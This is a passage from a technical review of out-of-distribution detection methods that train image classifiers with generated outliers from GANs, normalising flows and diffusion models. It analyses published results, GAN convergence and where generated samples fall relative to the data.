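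The reported AUROCs raise a different problem, because several are lower than the corresponding detection accuracy. For the jointly trained CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers, AUROC is 66.8% and detection accuracy is 74.2%. To see why this is odd, suppose that the best threshold accepts a share t of familiar images and a share f of outliers. Detection accuracy is then

$$A = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}$$

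Now suppose that the scores contain no other information, so that the order is random among the accepted images and random among the rejected ones. A familiar image beats an outlier whenever the detector accepts the familiar image and rejects the outlier. It wins half the time when both are on the same side of the threshold. The AUROC is therefore

$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}tf + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-f) = \frac{1 + t - f}{2} = A$$

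An AUROC below A means that the order within the two groups is, on balance, worse than random. The ROC curve plots t against f for every threshold. A concave ROC curve always has an area of at least A, so these curves cannot be concave.

AUROC is lower than detection accuracy in all three results for the jointly trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The same is true of all six results for ordinary VGGNets in the table above, where the differences are larger. For the ordinary SVHN classifier with LSUN as outliers, TNR95 is 46.3%, AUROC is 61.8% and detection accuracy is 78.2%. These numbers are consistent only if about a third or more of the LSUN scene photographs score higher, on average, than nine in ten of the SVHN house numbers. With AlexNet on the same data, AUROC is 89.8%, which is higher than the detection accuracy of 84.5%, as is usual.

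A network could in principle produce such figures by giving its very highest scores to outliers, but so could a mistake in computing the area under the curve. The published numbers are not enough to tell which happened. The same uncertainty applies to the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, which is worse than guessing even though the best threshold classifies 63.2% of the inputs correctly.

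TNR95 and detection accuracy don't depend on the area under the curve, so they are safer measures of the effect of joint training. On LSUN, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC rose by 34.4 points, but its detection accuracy rose by only 14.6.

### Joint training as a baseline in recent work

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes joint training among the baselines for a new method that generates outliers with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. The comparison uses CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Results are averaged over five test sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100.

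| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training, softmax score | 80.15% | 76.45% | 79.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Joint training with a GAN | 87.36% | 69.21% | 70.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outliers from a diffusion model | 10.67% | 97.42% | 78.03% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary training, softmax score | 48.08% | 90.01% | 87.64% |
| ImageNet-100 | Joint training with a GAN | 85.42% | 66.98% | 79.52% |
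| ImageNet-100 | Outliers from a diffusion model | 35.37% | 92.44% | 87.92% |

On these figures, joint training is worse than ordinary training. It has a higher FPR95 than the plain softmax score on all nine test sets, and its classification accuracy is eight to nine points lower. In the 2018 experiments, it improved detection on every test set and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The conditions differ in ways that could hurt a GAN. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet photographs are much harder to imitate than 32-by-32-pixel images. The loss of accuracy may also have contributed to poor detection, for the same reason that the VGGNet's 80% accuracy did.

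The GAN results call for some caution because the tables give neither the penalty weight nor the GAN's design, and only the new method's results come with standard deviations. The CIFAR-100 table also cites a different paper for the GAN results, one by Lee and other colleagues about a detector that measures distances between internal features. These results therefore don't overturn the ones on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but they don't support the idea that the gains carry over to harder datasets.

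The diffusion method uses an image encoder to compute features of the training images in a space aligned with the class names. Liao and colleagues select the features closest to a class boundary and push each one in small steps until the predicted class changes, then two steps further. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates 1,000 images per class from the altered features. A classifier then learns to separate these images from the training data. Its training uses a binary loss on its energy, a score computed from all the logits, instead of a penalty for non-uniform predictions.

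An experiment on CIFAR-100 tested placement more directly than the ordinary-GAN control by removing parts of this procedure. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected features without pushing them across the boundary, FPR95 was 99.61% and AUROC was 7.83%. The detector had learned to treat images much like the training data as outliers, and it ranked real outliers as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images in more than nine of ten pairs. Pushing randomly chosen features across a boundary gave an FPR95 of 44.26%, and using the features closest to a boundary lowered it to 10.67%.

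In this method at least, training on the samples either helped or did serious harm, depending on where they lay. But the samples lay near boundaries between classes, which are not necessarily at the edge of the data, and the binary loss may react more strongly to misplaced samples than the uniformity penalty does.

Part of the method's advantage also comes from data outside the training set. Stable Diffusion and the text encoder were pretrained on large collections of images and captions, whereas the GAN of Lee and colleagues was trained only on the classifier's training images. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, *VOS*, an older method that generates outliers in a classifier's feature space, had an FPR95 of 73.98%, modestly better than the plain softmax score.

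*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on pretrained models. A language model that accepts images lists what surrounds the main object in a training photograph, such as the bamboo around a panda. A diffusion model then gradually replaces the panda with those surroundings. After each pass, an ordinary image classifier computes an OOD score, and the score's gradient adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise.

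Li and colleagues also use a classifier's output to steer a generator towards useful outliers, as in joint training, but they keep the generator fixed and use the gradient to change the starting noise for one image at a time. They then fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the resulting images. On ImageNet, they report an FPR95 11.13 points lower and an AUROC 2.80 points higher than those of existing methods.

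## Unstable GAN training and the choice of a checkpoint

The benefit of joint training depends on what the generator produces while the classifier learns, and GAN training often goes wrong. The generator and the discriminator can oscillate instead of converging. Mode collapse can leave the generator producing only a few kinds of image. A generator can also imitate the training data so well that training on its "outliers" makes the classifier unsure about ordinary images. Developers must also decide when to stop, and they can't judge from the training losses how well the system will detect real outliers.

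### Why a GAN can circle its target

The game with two numbers that undermined the convergence claim of Lee and colleagues has a close counterpart in GAN training. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analyse a GAN with only two parameters. The training data consist of the single value 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator computes ψx as the logit for the probability that an input x came from the generator. Apart from a constant, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

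$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

With very small learning rates, the two parameters change as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by ψ and adding the results gives zero, so θ² + ψ² is constant. The pair therefore moves in a circle around (0, 0), the only point where both could stop.

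Suppose training starts with θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator learns that generated values are positive, and its growing slope pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0. With ordinary learning rates, updating both networks at once makes θ and ψ spiral outwards. When Mescheder and colleagues alternated the updates, as joint training does, θ and ψ kept cycling.

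Adding a gradient penalty on real data, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla_x D\|^2$, solves the problem in this example. The penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards zero, so θ² + ψ² shrinks whenever ψ is not zero. Mescheder and colleagues also prove that GANs with this penalty converge under more general conditions if training starts close enough to the solution. Earlier work had proved local convergence without a penalty for data that fill the input space, but natural images probably lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

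### What the classifier adds

This theory covers two networks, but the example is easy to extend to joint training. Suppose the classifier is most confident at 0, where the data lie, and less confident on both sides. The uniformity penalty k(θ) then falls as θ moves away from 0, and the generator also follows the gradient of βk. The same calculation now gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(\theta^2 + \psi^2\bigr) = -\beta\,\theta\,k'(\theta)$$

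The right-hand side is positive wherever k decreases away from the data. The circle then becomes an outward spiral, because the classifier pushes the generator away from the data and increases every overshoot.

A gradient penalty on the discriminator can counteract this only within limits. Close to the data, k(θ) is approximately k(0) − cθ²/2, where c measures how sharply it falls. The pair returns to (0, 0) after a small disturbance if

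$$\beta c < \gamma < \frac{1}{4\beta c}$$

For βc = 0.1, this allows any γ between 0.1 and 2.5. Below that range the oscillations grow, and above it the discriminator's slope stays too flat to pull the generator back. Once βc reaches 0.5, no value of γ works. Because c changes as the classifier learns, a γ that works early in training may fail later.

A real generator produces many different samples rather than a single number, so these limits don't apply to it directly. But the example shows that a convergence guarantee for a GAN can fail when a classifier is added to the training. It also shows that convergence is not enough, because at (0, 0) the generator reproduces the training data and supplies no outliers.

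### Mode collapse and the pull-away term

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to the ordinary GAN objective, which only requires the discriminator to separate real inputs from generated ones. If a single boundary does this, the generator can lower its loss by moving all its samples just past that boundary, even if they end up in the same place. If this happened in joint training, the classifier could satisfy the uniformity penalty by recognising only a few kinds of sample, much as the CIFAR-10 classifier did when its only outliers were house numbers.

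The pull-away term, which Lee and colleagues tested as a remedy, is the average squared cosine of the angle between pairs of generated samples. It equals 1 if all samples are copies of one image, about 0.1 if a large batch is split evenly among copies of ten mutually orthogonal images, and about 0.05 if there are twenty such images. It therefore penalises complete collapse heavily but hardly distinguishes moderate variety from high variety.

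The table shows how adding the term to joint training changed the results of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Test outliers | TNR95 | AUROC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.4% → 13.2% | 66.8% → 69.5% | 74.2% → 75.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 35.0% → 44.8% | 72.0% → 78.4% | 76.4% → 77.6% |
| LSUN | 39.1% → 49.1% | 75.1% → 80.7% | 77.8% → 78.7% |

On TinyImageNet and LSUN, every measure improved. On house numbers, AUROC rose while TNR95 fell to roughly the level of ordinary training. TNR95 depends on a single threshold, so it and AUROC can move in opposite directions. Detection accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points, which could be variation between runs. The SVHN classifier improved slightly on all three kinds of outlier, but had little room to improve.

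GAN training has become more reliable since then. Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one. This effectively places a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't satisfy the loss by crossing one boundary in one place. They also add gradient penalties on both real and generated images.

They tested the combination on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With a penalty on real images alone, training diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. This is consistent with the proof of Mescheder and colleagues, which covers only training that starts near the solution, as training rarely does. Adding a penalty on generated images made training stable under both losses. The generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the ordinary loss and all of them with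 the relativistic loss.

A joint method might benefit from this loss, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on generators meant to match the training data, not on one whose training also depends on a classifier's output.

### Replacing the GAN with a normalising flow

Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, keep the joint training but replace the GAN with a normalising flow. This is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code of the same size, which should follow a simple distribution $p_z$ such as a Gaussian. Running the network backwards turns random codes into images. Unlike a GAN, a flow can compute the density of any image:

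$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Training a flow maximises the average log-density of the training images, which discourages mode collapse. Suppose the data contain ten equally common classes and the model omits one. For an ideal GAN, this raises the loss by only 0.07, compared with 1.39 for a generator that misses the data entirely. For a flow, the loss grows without limit as the density it assigns to the missing class approaches zero.

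The flow also receives the gradient of the uniformity penalty on its own samples. Grcić and colleagues expect the two losses to balance at the edge of the data, as Lee and colleagues did for their GAN. The earlier calculation for an ideal generator suggests a different outcome. Suppose again that a ten-class classifier is 90% confident on all training data and gives a uniform prediction somewhere outside it. If an ideal flow places a share s of its samples on the data, the part of its loss that depends on s is

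$$-\log s + 1.76\,\beta s$$

At β = 1, the best share is 1/1.76, or 57%, compared with 21% for an ideal GAN. The flow covers the training data better, but more of its "outliers" look like training images. The remaining samples can lie anywhere the prediction is uniform, no matter how far that is from the data.

Grcić and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and report better detection with the flow than with a GAN on every measure. However, their GAN results are well below those that Lee and colleagues published for joint training. On LSUN, for example, they list a TNR95 of 26.8% instead of 39.1%. They list the GAN classifier's accuracy as 80.27%, exactly the same as for Lee and colleagues' control with an ordinary GAN, so Grcić and colleagues probably compared the flow with that control. The next table instead uses the published results for joint training and lists the GAN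 first and the flow second.

| Test outliers | TNR95 | AUROC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.4% → 14.8% | 66.8% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 78.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 35.0% → 33.7% | 72.0% → 79.7% | 76.4% → 73.3% |
| LSUN | 39.1% → 46.5% | 75.1% → 87.5% | 77.8% → 79.3% |

The flow has a higher AUROC on all three sets but a higher TNR95 only on LSUN. The AUROC comparison may overstate the flow's advantage, because the GAN's published AUROC values are oddly low given its detection accuracy. The classifier trained with the flow was also more accurate (85.98% compared with 81.39%), which could explain some of its better detection. On the other hand, Grcić and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 1 rather than tuning it on the test outliers.

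They also applied the method to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They pasted generated patches into street scenes, trained the network to make uniform predictions inside them, and tested it on photographs with small unfamiliar objects on the road. Patches from the trained flow gave almost the same FPR95 as patches of random noise, 26.8% against 27.0%, compared with 30.8% after ordinary training. The flow did somewhat better on average precision, which rewards a detector for ranking outlier pixels above familiar ones. Average precision rose from 3.9% to 4.9% with noise and to 6.8% with the flow.

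Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 raised average precision to 16.5%. There is no result for the ordinary network at that temperature, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depended on the generated patches.

### OpenGAN uses the discriminator as the detector

Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, drop the uniformity penalty. Their detector is the discriminator itself, whose output D(x) serves as the probability that an input belongs to a known class. The full objective is

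$$\max_D \min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(x)] + \lambda_o\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\log(1 - D(x))] + \lambda_G\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The middle term uses real outliers. Without it, the method is an ordinary GAN, which Kong and Ramanan call OpenGAN-0.

They also have the generator produce features instead of images. To get the features of real images, they first train a classifier on the known classes, then take the output of its last layer before the logits. For a ResNet-18 classifier, this is a list of 512 numbers per image. The discriminator compares the generated features with the real ones. The generator and discriminator are small, at about 2 megabytes each, and adding them leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

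Earlier attempts to detect outliers with a GAN's discriminator had worked poorly. If the generator were perfect, training would not teach the discriminator what distinguishes known inputs from unknown ones, so more training can make detection worse.

Kong and Ramanan saved the discriminator at different points in training and chose the checkpoint that best separated known inputs from a validation set of real outliers. They did this because neither the last checkpoint nor the one with the lowest training error worked. The discriminator could usually recognise generated samples easily, but how well it did so had no visible correlation with how well it detected real unknown classes.

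In their first experiment, they treated some classes of a dataset as unknown. They trained the GAN on six of the ten classes of MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, or on 20 of the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The table gives AUROC averaged over five random choices of classes.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax score | OpenGAN-0 on pixels | OpenGAN-0 on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
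| SVHN | 88.6% | 88.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 79.5% | 90.7% |

Using features instead of pixels raised AUROC by more than ten points on SVHN and TinyImageNet but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the discriminator with pixels was no better than the softmax score. The discriminator of BiGAN, a different GAN design, also improved, from 88.0% on SVHN pixels to 99.3% on SVHN features.

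These results may be too favourable, because Kong and Ramanan appear to have measured AUROC on the same validation data they used to choose the checkpoint. If so, the table shows results for each GAN's best checkpoint, which a developer without examples of the unknown classes could not identify.

### How many real outliers the method still needs

In a second experiment, Kong and Ramanan treated all 200 classes of TinyImageNet as known and took outliers from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They used one of these four sets at a time for training or selection and tested on all four. To keep selection separate from testing, the averages below include only the twelve combinations in which the test outliers came from a different set.

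| Use of the real outliers | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
|---|---|---|
| Train a binary classifier, no GAN | 51.2% | 89.3% |
| Select a checkpoint (OpenGAN-0) | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Train the discriminator alongside generated samples (OpenGAN) | 95.9% | 98.0% |

A classifier that learned from real outliers alone did badly on new ones, especially when it worked from pixels. Using the same outliers only to select a checkpoint worked much better. One likely reason is that choosing one of about 50 checkpoints conveys less than six bits of information, far too little to memorise a set of images.

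The selected checkpoint can still perform poorly. When CIFAR-10 images were used to select the checkpoint for the pixel version, its AUROC on MNIST was only 55.0%. The feature version's lowest AUROC in any combination was 93.4%. Digits and street scenes also look very different from most of TinyImageNet, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about outliers that resemble the known classes.

The third, harder experiment used pixels in Cityscapes photographs that belong to none of the 19 standard classes, such as those showing a stroller. OpenGAN-0 on features had an AUROC of 70.9%, slightly below the softmax score's 72.1%, even though real outlier pixels from ten images were used to select the checkpoint. A binary classifier trained on real outlier pixels reached 86.1%, and adding generated features raised this to 88.5%, so most of the improvement came from the real outliers.

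OpenGAN therefore only partly achieves the original goal of needing no real outliers. On the easier tasks, it needed outliers only to select a usable discriminator, and these could come from an unrelated dataset. On street scenes, it also needed them in training. Kong and Ramanan warn that a biased validation set could severely harm detection without the developer noticing. The joint training of Lee and colleagues similarly depends on real outliers, since they tuned it on the same kinds of outlier that they used in the test.

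### An independent rerun

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 methods, including OpenGAN, using shared settings for training and tuning. It divides outliers into near ones, which resemble the training data in style, and far ones, which differ more obviously. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones include digits, clothing and textures. Judging by the order in which the results list the methods, the AUROCs in the last two columns are OpenGAN's.

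| Training data | Softmax score, near | Softmax score, far | OpenGAN, near | OpenGAN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.5% | 98.5% | 42.5% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 36.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 77.6% | 69.6% | 76.0% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, OpenGAN did worse than chance. Its published averages are 68.8% on near outliers and 73.0% on far outliers, but its results on the individual datasets average 49.6% and 48.6%, so at least some of the figures are wrong. Both pairs of averages are well below the softmax score's 86.2% and 88.6% on the same three datasets.

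Yang and colleagues ran every method only once, so a single result is hard to interpret when performance varies so much between checkpoints. The settings they used for all methods also seem to have hurt other methods. Outlier Exposure reached only 76.4% on near and 75.2% on far outliers for CIFAR-10, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that it clearly improved on the softmax score. Yang and colleagues used TinyImageNet for training outliers and acknowledge that some of its images belong to the known classes.

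So the rerun is weak evidence about how well OpenGAN can perform under ideal conditions. It is better evidence that someone using the method with standard settings may not get the published results, and that the plain softmax score, which needs no GAN, can be the safer choice.

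## Where the generated samples fall

Detection scores alone can't show whether a generator produces samples at the edge of the data, because crude images and accidental label smoothing may also change the scores. A generated sample can fall between known classes but inside the data, at the outer edge of the data, or far away. Only samples at the outer edge have the effect Lee and colleagues intended. Training on samples inside the data makes the classifier less sure about ordinary inputs, and training on distant samples may do little to make it less sure about unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data.

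### A class boundary is easier to find than the edge

Suppose two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds in a plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier predicts the correct probabilities, the difference between its two logits is four times the horizontal coordinate.

| Point | Location | Density of the data, relative to a cloud's centre | Classifier's confidence |
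|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Between the classes, inside the data | 27% | 50% |
| (2, 3) | Outer edge | 1.1% | 99.97% |
| (5, 0) | Outer edge | 1.1% | above 99.99% |
| (0, 50) | Far away | effectively 0% | 50% |
| (50, 0) | Far away | effectively 0% | above 99.99% |

Confidence depends on the ratio between the class densities, so the classifier is unsure only near the vertical line halfway between the clouds and stays confident at the outer edge. A generator trained to produce samples with uncertain predictions will therefore reach the class boundary first. The GAN loss then moves the samples toward the middle of that line, where training data are common. Samples there are ambiguous but ordinary inputs, since about 6% of the training points lie within half a unit of the line.

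If the data for two classes form clusters that are far apart, the space between them is empty, and a sample generated on the class boundary is a real outlier. But such samples cover only the side of each cluster that faces the other.

The low-density boundary of the training distribution is easily confused with the classifier's decision boundary. Lee and colleagues describe their samples as lying on the low-density boundary, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020), which trains a GAN with a similar uniformity penalty, describes its samples as lying on the decision boundary.

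In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) compare how softmax and density scores detect outliers in the space of a network's last hidden-layer features. At the threshold that accepts 95% of training inputs, a softmax score flags an outlier roughly when it lies closer to a class boundary than 95% of the training data does. A density score flags any outlier that falls outside the training clusters.

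An experiment in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that one of the two scores can change without the other in trained networks. As the training set grew, the average density of test images in the network's feature space rose, meaning the images became more similar to the training data. The average entropy of the softmax predictions, which reflects how ambiguous the images are, stayed about the same.

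Confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity also causes errors in practice. In semantic segmentation, Grcić and colleagues observed that networks tend to give low maximum softmax scores to pixels on the border between two objects, so the detector flags them as outliers. Suppose a network with 19 classes gives a border pixel two logits of 10 and an unfamiliar pixel one logit of 3.3, with all other logits at 0. Their maximum scores are 50% and 60%, so the border pixel looks less familiar. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 changes the scores to 12% and 7%, so the border pixel correctly scores higher.

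### Limits of the two-cluster picture

If the classifier has two classes, assigning them equal probability makes the uniformity penalty zero. If it has ten, splitting the probability equally between two of them is still far from uniform and lowers the penalty only partly, so the generator gains less from placing samples on the boundary between two classes.

Deep networks also differ from the ideal classifier in the example. Pearce and colleagues argue that the later layers of a deep network keep only the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to activate these features weakly or in unusual combinations, and both usually lower confidence. In their illustration, a small network trained on three classes of MNIST digits maps pictures of clothing to the region where its predictions are uncertain. Across the datasets and networks they survey, softmax confidence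 reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99%, so it can identify many outliers that are not near any ambiguous training image.

That helps a generator find outliers, but perhaps not the ones it needs. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence failed mostly because outliers and training data overlapped in the last layer's features. Images near the edge of the data are especially likely to share features with the training images. If this overlap makes the classifier confident about them, a generator that avoids confident predictions will avoid them too.

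### The pre-trained classifier

Lee and colleagues plotted generated points to support their claim about where the samples fall. The training data formed two Gaussian clouds. Samples from an ordinary GAN covered the dense parts of the clouds, while samples from a GAN with the uniformity penalty formed a ring around the data.

But the fixed classifier in this demonstration had already learned to be unsure on outliers from a square around the clouds, with each side running from −10 to 10. Vernekar and colleagues object that this exposed the classifier to the outliers the generator was supposed to find. A developer who already had such outliers could train the classifier on them directly.

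Despite this objection, the plots suggest that the two losses can balance at the edge of the data if the classifier is already unsure outside it. The outliers filled the square instead of tracing the edge, so the pre-training could direct the generator to regions without data but not keep it close to the data. The GAN loss presumably kept the samples close. Joint training has to reach the same balance without the pre-training, and the plots don't show whether it can.

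Vernekar and colleagues removed the pre-training and trained the GAN and classifier together on two clouds of points in a plane. After much tuning, the generated samples lay close to the data but followed only part of its edge. They also varied too little to improve detection.

A later paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), describes the same result in three dimensions. The two classes lay on opposite parts of a sphere's surface, and the generated samples again stayed near the data without surrounding it. Both papers show the missing coverage in plots but give no number for it.

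They conclude that a generator which fails on such simple data would have even more trouble in higher dimensions. However, Liu and Regier (2020), in *An Empirical Comparison of GANs and Normalizing Flows for Density Estimation*, searched extensively over designs and training settings for ordinary GANs and found none that modelled their simple low-dimensional datasets well, though several normalising flows did. The poor coverage in two and three dimensions may therefore reflect a general weakness of GANs on such data, in which case it is weaker evidence about images, for which developers have designed specialised networks.

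GANs trained on images may miss the outer parts of a distribution. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) calls this boundary distortion and tests for it by training a classifier on labelled GAN samples and measuring its accuracy on real data. The classifier was only about as accurate as one trained on a sample of the real data at least 100 times smaller. *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)* (2021) also notes that GANs tend to learn the bulk of a distribution better than its low-probability regions.

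These findings concern GANs meant to copy their training data, so they don't show how a uniformity penalty changes coverage. But they give reason to doubt that the GAN loss will pull samples towards every part of the edge.

### Samples on image data

For images, the direct evidence is mostly how the samples look. Lee and colleagues repeated their demonstration on MNIST with a classifier they had pre-trained to be unsure on Gaussian noise. Their GAN's samples looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, but some were still what they call "new digit-like images".

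A generated image could be a good boundary sample if it has digit-like strokes but is not a digit. It could also be an ordinary digit in unusual handwriting, in which case training on it would make the classifier unsure about a familiar input. The pre-training would not necessarily prevent this, because a classifier can learn to recognise noise without learning to distinguish digits from similar images that are not digits.

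Sricharan and Srivastava trained the same kind of generator on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 47 classes and a penalty weight of 1. They report that its samples looked like complete characters similar to the training data. This fits the result that, with an ideal generator, joint training can end with the generator copying the data. However, they were comparing the generator with their own alternative, and a few selected images can't show how often it produced complete characters.

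Detection tests in the later paper by Vernekar and colleagues provide indirect evidence. The tests compared joint training with other detectors on MNIST and on the clothing images of FashionMNIST. The table gives FPR95 for the softmax score of an ordinary classifier, then for joint training.

| Test outliers | MNIST classifier | FashionMNIST classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The other of the two datasets | 1.6% → 7.9% | 84.5% → 87.4% |
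| EMNIST letters | 28.0% → 31.0% | 88.1% → 87.3% |
| NotMNIST (printed letters) | 13.1% → 26.5% | 83.1% → 78.9% |
| Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | 0.0% → 0.0% | 39.0% → 59.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% → 0.0% | 99.1% → 32.2% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% → 0.0% | 96.9% → 71.0% |
| Points on a large sphere around the data | 0.8% → 21.6% | 97.2% → 99.3% |

On MNIST, joint training never helped and often made detection worse. On FashionMNIST, the large improvements were on noise. Results on images of characters changed little or got worse, apart from a small gain on printed letters. This pattern is consistent with the useful samples being crude images from early in training. Samples surrounding the clothing images should have helped more with MNIST digits and EMNIST letters.

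The comparison is limited evidence about where the generated samples fall, because Vernekar and colleagues were proposing a competing method and do not describe how they tuned joint training. When they trained on only the first five classes of each dataset, joint training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with no clear advantage on average.

### How one could measure location

For image data, there appears to be no published measurement of where this method's samples fall. Such a measurement could use nearest-neighbour distances, density estimates or human labels.

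Two distances would show whether the generated samples are close to the training data and whether they cover its whole edge. The first is from each generated sample to the nearest training input, and the second is from each point on the edge to the nearest generated sample. Suppose the data form a single cloud with a radius of 3, and the generator puts all its samples just outside the right side. The first distance is close to zero for every sample, but the point on the opposite side of the edge is about 6 units from the nearest sample. On images, the second distance is hard to measure because trustworthy edge points are hard to obtain.

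Density is easier to estimate with a normalising flow. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) computes the log-likelihood of every synthetic sample and treats samples with high values as well inside the distribution and those with lower values as near or beyond its boundary. A developer could also score a GAN's samples with a separately trained flow. But Grcić and colleagues cite findings that such models tend to assign simple outliers a higher likelihood than complex training images, so a high likelihood in pixel space is weak evidence that a sample lies inside the data distribution.

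If people labelling a generator's MNIST samples recognised most of them as ordinary digits, the samples would clearly be in the wrong place. But recognising only a few would not show that the samples lie near the boundary, since they might be anywhere outside the data.

*Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports the nearest published test. Moon and colleagues trained a classifier on known classes from CIFAR-10, then measured how well it separated generated samples from those classes. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. GAN samples usually landed near the edges of the regions where the classifier was confident, and sometimes inside them. Moon and colleagues rate these samples as moderately difficult for the classifier.

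That result somewhat supports the idea that a GAN can produce samples near the edge. But it describes how the classifier responds to the samples, which may not reflect where they lie relative to the data, and a distance between whole distributions does not measure coverage. The experiment also doesn't show where Lee and colleagues' generator places its samples.

Moon and colleagues train a generator whose objective, as printed, is the same as that of Lee and colleagues apart from a constant. They add a second network, Copycat, which imitates the classifier's internal features and produces harder examples well inside the regions where the classifier is confident. Because these examples closely resemble known classes, their training target is an equal mix of the uniform distribution and the original label.

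Other methods use the generator's loss to control where samples fall. *OMASGAN* (2021) has one term for the distance between each generated point and the data and another for how widely the points disperse, so it addresses closeness and coverage directly, without relying on a classifier's uncertainty. Explicit boundary generators can still fail. According to *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, an earlier one called FenceGAN could not form a boundary around data with several separate clusters.

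### ConfGAN looks for confident mistakes

Sricharan and Srivastava changed the target instead. In ConfGAN, which they presented in 2018, the generator looks for inputs outside the data on which the classifier is confident. The classifier then learns to be unsure about them. The two generators have these objectives:

$$\text{Lee and colleagues:}\quad \min_G \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_\theta)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]$$

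$$\text{ConfGAN:}\quad \max_G \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, U)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\bigl[\log(1 - D(x))\bigr]$$

Changing from minimising to maximising reverses both terms. This trains the generator to produce samples that the classifier labels confidently and the discriminator classifies as generated. Reversing only the classifier's term would have failed, because it would have trained the generator to produce realistic samples that the classifier labels confidently, and the training data already contain such samples.

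The table includes the three images from the earlier ten-class digit classifier example and adds a fourth, a fragment of a 7. β is again 1.

| Generated image | D | Top class probability | Original objective (lower is better) | ConfGAN objective (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing 7 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Malformed digit | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
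| Fragment of a 7 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.77 | 2.17 |

The original generator is still most likely to produce the malformed digit. ConfGAN is most likely to produce the fragment, on which the classifier is still wrongly confident. Lee and colleagues' generator would be less likely to produce the fragment than any other image in the table.

The classifier minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(U‖P), because it gives stronger gradients, while the generator maximises the reverse KL divergence, KL(P‖U). Sricharan and Srivastava connect this choice to the switch to maximisation but do not explain it further.

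A likely reason is that the forward divergence can be very high even when two classes tie, which makes it a poor measure of confidence for a generator to maximise. Suppose two of ten classes each have a probability of almost one half, and the other eight each have one millionth. The forward divergence is then 8.89, compared with 3.82 for a prediction with 99% on one class. The reverse divergence correctly ranks the confident prediction higher, at 2.22 compared with 1.61 for the tie.

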